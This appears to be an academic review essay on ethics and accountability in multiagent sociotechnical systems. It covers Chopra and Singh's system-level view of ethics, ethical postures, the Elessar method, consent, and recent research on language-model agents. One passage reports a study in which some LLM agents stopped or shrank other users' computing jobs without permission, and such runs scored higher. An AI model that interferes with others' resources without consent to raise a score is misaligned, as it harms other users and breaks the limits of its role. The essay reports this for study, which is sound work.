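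Of Gibbons's four remedies, a software agent can provide redress, as when the drone delivered the late supplies. It can also guarantee non-repetition, perhaps more dependably than a person, because a new norm takes effect as soon as the operator installs it. But it can pay compensation only if somebody gives it the money, and that person then bears the cost. A sanction works only on someone who has something to lose. If the shopkeeper lowers the ordering agent's spending limit, the agent may adjust its plans, but the loss falls on the shop, which runs out of umbrellas.

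Cranefield and Oren cite a distinction by Jonathan Fox that fits this division. Accountability is soft when an institution must answer questions, and becomes hard only if someone can also impose sanctions or compensation. A software agent can offer the soft form by itself, but the hard form needs a person or an organisation behind the agent.

Even when a person must be held accountable, it may be the wrong one. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes the fatal 2018 accident involving an Uber self-driving car. The automated system failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake. People argued over whether Uber, the system's manufacturer or the safety driver was at fault, and the case ended five years later when the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Unlike the bank teller, the driver had some control, because the job was to supervise the car.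 But the driver could not have explained why the system failed to brake or prevented the same failure in other cars.

It is harder to find the right person to hold accountable when agents from several companies work together. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog, describes systems in which one agent receives a user's request and delegates parts of it to specialised agents, often built by other companies. She argues that the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent. The Turin group's first principle has a similar limitation, because it requires all the relevant interactions to take place in one organisation. To build a chain of accounts across several companies, each company would have to agree to answer the next, and one that expects a lawsuit has good reason to refuse.

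People's individual shares of responsibility may also add up to less than the harm seems to call for, because each person contributed little or understood little of what was happening. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* raises this problem and notes that many philosophers regard some groups as agents in their own right. The group itself could then bear the remaining responsibility if it is a company, which has money to pay compensation and procedures it can change. This would help much less with a temporary team of people and software agents, which has no funds of its own and may no longer exist when someone asks for an explanation.

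## The sociotechnical system as the thing to be designed

In both the mortgage case and the imagined earthquake, everyone followed the norms and the results were still bad. A more ethical lending program or delivery robot would probably have helped less than better norms. Generalising from cases like the mortgage lender's, Chopra and Singh ask whether a sociotechnical system is ethical before asking whether any agent in it is, and they want designers to work on the whole system of people, organisations, agents and norms.

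### Judging the system before the agent

In Victor Hugo's novel *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Chopra and Singh assume that stealing is wrong and that letting your sister starve is also wrong if you can prevent it, which leaves Valjean no ethical option. They fault the novel's French society for putting him in this position and decline to judge him.

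That verdict would not help Valjean decide what to do, but it changes where a designer looks for a remedy. Agent designers already considered the social setting when they wrote an agent's rules. Chopra and Singh want to write down the setting itself as norms that people can check and revise.

Their example is a system for driverless cars, in which each norm serves a value. To promote well-being, the owner authorises the manufacturer to update the car's software, and the manufacturer commits to installing every update the regulator requires. To promote speed and safety, the road authorities commit to providing current information about road conditions. The manufacturer may record how the car operates but, to protect privacy, may not share the data with third parties without consent. For safety, owners may not use a car without a certificate of roadworthiness, and the regulator commits to investigating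 incidents.

Most of these norms bind the owner, the manufacturer or the authorities, and hardly any govern how the car drives. The conduct of these parties determines how safe the car is long before it encounters a pedestrian. The system also includes some regimentation, because the manufacturer must fit a device that disables the car after an hour's driving without a certificate. But the owner can override it by declaring an emergency, so a family can still get to hospital.

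The list is incomplete because, as Chopra and Singh point out, a manufacturer could listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements without breaking any of these norms, although this would damage privacy. They therefore describe governance as a continuing process with three activities. In design, stakeholders ask whether the norms meet everyone's requirements and whether anyone has been left out. In enactment, they check whether the parties behave as expected, such as whether garages install the updates. In adaptation, they revise the norms in light of what happened. For example, if one model of car handles an unforeseen situation better than the others, the regulator can add the relevant part of that model's control method to the safety standard.

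Chopra and Singh define a system S as ethical at time t, from the point of view of a set of values V, if and only if S's outcomes align with V at that time. A system with admirable norms can therefore be unethical, and poor governance can make an ethical system unethical later. The values may be the system's own or those of another system. For example, many people would condemn a healthcare system that leaves people uninsured because they were already ill. Those who run it may have different values from its critics, or they may share those values but have written bad norms.

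### What dilemmas are good for

Chopra and Singh are critical of the trolley problem, the philosophers' dilemma on which the runaway mine train is based. They describe studies that collect people's opinions on such dilemmas as "little more than parlor games". Centuries of moral philosophy have produced many useful principles but no universal answer, and no agent could compute all the consequences of its actions. Chopra and Singh observe that driving schools teach pupils to keep their hands on the wheel and stay off the phone, rather than how to resolve moral dilemmas.

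*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) draws on the legal scholar Barbara Fried's analysis of trolley problems. In a typical trolley problem, an individual makes a single decision, the outcome is certain and almost immediate, and nobody has to apply the same reasoning to many varied cases. A car manufacturer, by contrast, is an institution that sets a policy for a whole fleet and has to trade off uncertain risks over many years.

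A defender of Dignum can accept much of this, because Chopra and Singh attack a different use of dilemmas from hers. Dignum uses dilemmas mainly to ask who should decide, and her smart highway removes the dilemma by changing the surroundings, which is what Chopra and Singh would want for Valjean. They also cite her for the point that ethical standards depend on social and cultural context. Their own argument relies on a dilemma too, since Valjean's lack of a good option is what makes his society look faulty.

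Better governance cannot remove every conflict either, so a committee that writes a hospital's priority rule still has to consider what to do with one dose and two patients. This defence of using dilemmas is weaker for opinion surveys, since people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas are a poor guide to what they do. Dilemmas therefore seem more useful for testing a draft norm than for working out an agent's ethics from a poll.

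### Stakeholders, principals and ethical postures

Two years later, Singh and three colleagues turned this view into a research agenda, *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020), which they presented in the track for speculative ideas at AAMAS 2020. They divide a running system into two tiers. The social tier contains the principals, who are people and organisations. The technical tier contains the agents that act for the principals, along with resources such as databases and sensors.

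They also distinguish principals from other stakeholders. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in how the system is specified or run, while a principal also takes part and makes decisions. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient generally is not. Value-sensitive design instead distinguishes direct from indirect stakeholders by whether they use the technology.

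An "ethical posture" is a policy for dealing with other people's value preferences. An agent's individual posture determines how it responds to the preferences of the people its actions affect. A systemic posture determines how the system's specification treats all its stakeholders. A utilitarian system maximises stakeholders' total welfare, even if that welfare is spread unevenly, while an egalitarian one minimises the disparity in how well it satisfies their preferences.

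Murukannaiah and colleagues mention a phone in a library, where the stakeholders include the caller, the person called, people nearby and the library. Suppose Maya is in the library when her brother calls because his car has broken down. The table gives invented satisfaction scores from 0 to 10.

| Maya's phone | Brother | Maya | Each reader | Total with 2 readers | Total with 20 readers | Largest gap |
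|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 10 | 9 | 3 | 25 | 79 | 7 |
| Vibrates | 7 | 6 | 5 | 23 | 113 | 2 |
| Stays silent | 1 | 2 | 8 | 19 | 163 | 7 |

A utilitarian system lets the phone ring when two readers are nearby but silences it when there are 20, because the readers' small gains in quiet add up, and the brother is left at the roadside. An egalitarian system makes the phone vibrate in both cases.

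However, minimising disparity has the well-known flaw that it can favour an option that is bad for everyone. If the library blocked all phone signals and everyone's satisfaction fell to 1, the gap would be zero and blocking would count as the best option. John Rawls's maximin rule avoids this by selecting the option that is best for whoever is worst off. Here it also selects vibration, which leaves nobody below 5.

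Principals need not share the system's posture. The library may require phones to vibrate, but Maya's agent could give great weight to her brother's need and ring anyway. Others might then sanction her, for instance by glaring at her or asking her to leave.

The agenda consists of six research questions:

1. How should engineers represent a system and its agents so that they can reason about ethics?
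2. How can an agent take account of the preferences of its user and other principals, as well as the system's norms?
3. How can engineers verify that a specification meets the stakeholders' requirements under a given posture?
4. How can stakeholders use simulation to see what would happen when people with different postures use the system?
5. How can an agent learn its user's value preferences?
6. How can stakeholders negotiate a specification that fits their values?

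One suggestion for decision-making is an agent that accumulates "guilt" on its user's behalf when it acts against other people's preferences, and avoids actions that would add to that guilt. Verification might show that a phone agent always ranks safety above privacy, so it rings loudly whenever a relative calls. A simulation could then estimate how often this would break norms and attract sanctions if the owner spent most days in meetings.

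### Elessar: weighing everyone's values

Three of the same researchers worked on the second question with Hui Guo in *Elessar* (Ajmeri et al., 2020). *Elessar* calls compliance with norms "a weak standard for ethicality" because a legitimate action can still be unfair. Its agents consider the values of everyone an action affects, and may break a norm.

In their example, Frank, a student, visits Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, that he will share his location when he is away from home. He enjoys sharing it widely, but this would also reveal Harold's location, which Harold has forbidden him to make public. Frank's agent can share the location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

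For each person and each value, the agent calculates a loss,

w × (best − actual) / (best − worst),

where w is the value's weight for that person, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest scores that any option gives it. If all the options score the same, the loss is zero. The agent adds up the losses to get a total S and also records the largest single loss R. It then rescales S and R to run from 0 to 1 and averages them to get Q, which should be as low as possible. The table separates Frank's losses from Harold's, using the paper's numbers.

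| Share with | Frank's loss | Harold's loss | Total (S) | Largest single loss (R) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The agent tells only Grace. A purely utilitarian agent would have told everyone, because that has the lowest total.

In this example R is the worst loss on a single value, although Ajmeri and colleagues present it as the worst loss to an individual, in the spirit of Rawls. When only Grace knows, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security. His total loss of 5 is larger than the 4 Harold loses when everyone knows, so an agent that protected the person with the largest overall loss would not have chosen to share only with Grace. The choice may still be right, since Harold had forbidden public sharing.

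The researchers then simulated a society of 580 agents whose preferences came from a survey of 58 university students. The agents moved between eight places, such as a library, an airport and a drug rehabilitation centre, and decided who to share a location with. Elessar agents gave users an average experience score of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for agents that took a majority vote, 1.23 for those that considered only their own user and 1.07 for those that always chose the most private option anyone preferred.

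The difference was larger for the people who did worst. The lowest experience in each interaction averaged −0.57 with Elessar and −1.14 or below with the other three methods. These figures count each person's experience as a whole, so they are better evidence of fairness than the worked example. The most private option did worst on both measures, probably because secrecy is not always in people's interest. One respondent wanted everyone to know where they were during a hurricane. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, majority voting had a very slightly higher average than Elessar, but Elessar still did better for the worst-off.

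The simulated agents knew everyone's preferences, but real people may misstate theirs. If Harold's weight on privacy counts for so much, someone who merely dislikes being mentioned could claim the same weight. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and suggest sanctions or guilt as safeguards.

### Consent

An agent that weighs everyone's losses can still override a person who objects, if the others gain enough. Singh argues that an agent should, ideally, have the consent of anyone its action may harm. Consent distinguishes borrowing from stealing, and can make an action legitimate even when it intrudes on someone else's authority. Before Alice's agent posts a picture of her with her friends, it should find out whether they agree, instead of calculating whether her pleasure exceeds their embarrassment.

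Singh finds two competing accounts of consent in law and philosophy. In the first, consent is a choice in a person's mind, but this does not explain how a private thought gives someone else permission. In the second, consent is an act of communication, but this makes it hard to handle mistakes, such as a friend pressing the wrong button.

To combine the two, he adapts three standards of validity from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Under the objective standard, the person must communicate consent freely. Under the subjective standard, the person must be capable of consenting, intend to consent, pay attention and have true beliefs about the relevant facts. Under the practical standard, the system's norms must allow the consent, and the party receiving it must not dominate or mislead the person giving it. A click on a website's privacy terms often fails several of these tests, because visitors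 seldom understand how companies will combine their data and cannot negotiate the terms.

Asking everyone is not always possible. Maya's phone cannot consult 20 readers before it rings, so it has to rely on the library's norms, and one could say that readers accept those norms by coming in. John Locke similarly argued that people tacitly consent to a country's laws by living there. Singh cites the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who objected that this makes consent meaningless, because the government treats people who never consented exactly like those who did. In her view, a government's legitimacy depends on its moral quality, and people may have a duty to resist a tyranny.

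Her objection matters more for systems that people cannot easily opt out of. A reader who dislikes the library's rules can read at home, but few people can avoid using the roads or the health service. Some harmful decisions also have to be justified without consent. A bank may fairly refuse a mortgage to someone who cannot afford it, although no applicant consents to a refusal. In such cases, the applicant needs a fair rule and a way to challenge the decision.

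### Who corrects an unjust system?

Chopra and Singh say that a system's norms are "its ethics for all practical purposes", meaning that someone who takes on a role, such as driver or nurse, should normally concentrate on the norms of that role. This is usually sensible, because an agent can check a clear norm much more easily than it can apply a theory of justice, and others can predict what it will do.

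The advice fails when the norms are unjust. As safeguards, Chopra and Singh leave agents free to break a norm and account for it afterwards, and they let governance turn a useful violation into a new rule. They also note how far norms on slavery and women's rights have changed over two centuries. But their definition would count a slave-owning society as ethical from its slave owners' point of view if its outcomes matched their values. Abolitionists could call it unethical from theirs, and nothing in the definition favours the abolitionists. The definition makes the disagreement explicit, but somebody still has to argue that one set of values is better, which raises van de Poel's question about what people have reason to value.

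Adding ethical principles does not solve the problem either. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed the principles that computer scientists had used and found difficulties with every one. Equality of opportunity, for example, can hold in theory even when only a small minority has a realistic chance of benefiting. They suggest weighing several principles against each other, which again requires someone to judge how much each one should count.

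The outcome therefore depends heavily on who takes part. In the negotiation that Murukannaiah and colleagues propose, each offer specifies the whole system, and a stakeholder can accept it, reject it or make a counteroffer. A hospital patient should have a say as a stakeholder, even without being a principal. But a patient who arrives unconscious next year cannot take part in the negotiation, and patients who do take part may defer to the physicians. *Fair Agents* (2026) cites an argument that systems should be designed with the communities they affect, because the developers who often control the design may not share those communities' values.

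Some norms emerge without negotiation. *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems* warns that exploitative norms can emerge when agents act only out of self-interest. Jessica Woodgate and colleagues developed RAWL·E to counter this by building Rawls's ethics into agents' decisions. The method could help agents avoid reproducing an exploitative custom, but people living under one may need a remedy that does not depend on how other people's agents work.

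Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, describe what such a remedy might involve. Their example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to find welfare fraud. Whether the system is fair depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether officials may depart from its advice and whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations. Citizens also need a chance to object, provide further evidence and appeal to an independent body. A real case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax agency used an AI system that wrongly placed many citizens in high-risk categories.

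An appeal lets a person outside the original negotiation challenge its result. Kudina and van de Poel are also more cautious than Chopra and Singh about design. Some sociotechnical systems are, strictly speaking, too complex for anyone to design, although people can still design particular interventions.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

In the usual picture of a sociotechnical system, each principal has a separate agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this arrangement with agents built on large language models. They compared two setups, one in which each user had a separate agent and one in which a single "coordinator" served all the users. The users had no common goal but had to share a limited resource.

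In one set of tests, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a software release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone with a routine appointment. The table gives average results for two of the models when the agents in a team could communicate. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best achievable. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

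| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth set, personal assistants arranged a meal or trip for a group in which one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

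The teams failed in different ways. As the groups sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. The personal assistants mostly had a timing problem. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed it, but it had reached that agent's working context in only 47–67%, depending on the model.

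Changing the rules and roles closed much of the gap, which supports Chopra and Singh's emphasis on the system. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they had a team lead with no jobs of its own that was told to maximise the value of the completed work. At the clinic, giving every agent new instructions raised Opus 5's success from 71% to 95%. The coordinator reached 84%, but the comparison is not quite fair because the extra instructions were for the teams.

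The personal assistants needed regimentation, because written house rules against overriding other agents and checking out early helped but still left the teams well below the coordinator. The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 met the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the check.

The computing test also shows how the choice of posture affects the verdict. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the score was the total value of the finished work. A utilitarian would count this as an improvement, but Singh's condition of consent would rule it out. (Another model judged whether the owners had agreed, and the researchers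 did not check its judgements against those of people.)

A coordinator is therefore not always the better design, even when it gets more done. Users would have to show all their requests to one agent and trust it to treat them fairly, which rival companies or a divorcing couple may not want to do. If each user has a separate agent, that agent can at least argue the user's case. Paliskara and colleagues add that systems that arise without a designer may have no team lead, as when people's agents happen to meet in the same code repository.

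### How far research on language-model agents has followed

Research on AI agents built from language models has only partly adopted this view. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) complain that most of the discussion treats each agent as if it were alone in its environment. In their comparison with older multiagent research, they mark norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled" in the newer systems. They also accept some of the blame, because their own research community failed to communicate its results.

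The Dignums warn against turning norms into simple constraints. People accept that a man will break the speed limit to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth, and such exceptions reveal the values behind a norm. Because the exceptions are rare and varied, the Dignums expect language models to have trouble learning them from data. They also ask who defines the norms and whose objectives a system optimises, but leave these questions for future work.

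*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the sociotechnical view. This survey of more than 200 publications treats aligning agents with human values as a governance problem that includes how agents interact and how people organise them. But it takes the top-down perspective of developers and regulators. It covers universal values and those of nations, industries and particular organisations, but explicitly leaves out those of individuals. Harold's wish for privacy would count only if it matched a value at one of those levels.

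Other reviews suggest that many researchers do not specify whose values they mean. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined 281 papers on socially desirable behaviour in language technology. Their most common label for what a paper was trying to align was "underspecified", and the papers often did not define the population whose judgements should count. *ValueFlow* (2026) notes that most tests of models' values examine a single agent under fixed instructions, so they reveal little about how values change when agents influence one another.

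One exception is *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026), which proposes communities of people and language-model agents with explicit governance, close to what Chopra and Singh had in mind. The norms usually take a different form, though. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), developers put them into plain-language instructions or the model learns them in training, and developers rarely write them in formal logic.

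This difference leads *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) to object that the definition of norms from older multiagent research cannot apply to language models. That definition assumes that somebody designed the agents' reasoning, whereas researchers may not know what mechanisms operate inside a language model. The objection is strong against theories that explain how an agent represents a norm and decides to follow it. It has less force against Chopra and Singh, who treat norms as public relationships that exist regardless of what the agent believes or intends. A clinic can require agents to rebook every patient they displace, and check the calendar for compliance, without knowing how the agents reason. It is harder to predict whether they will comply next time, or how they will interpret the rule in a case that nobody anticipated.
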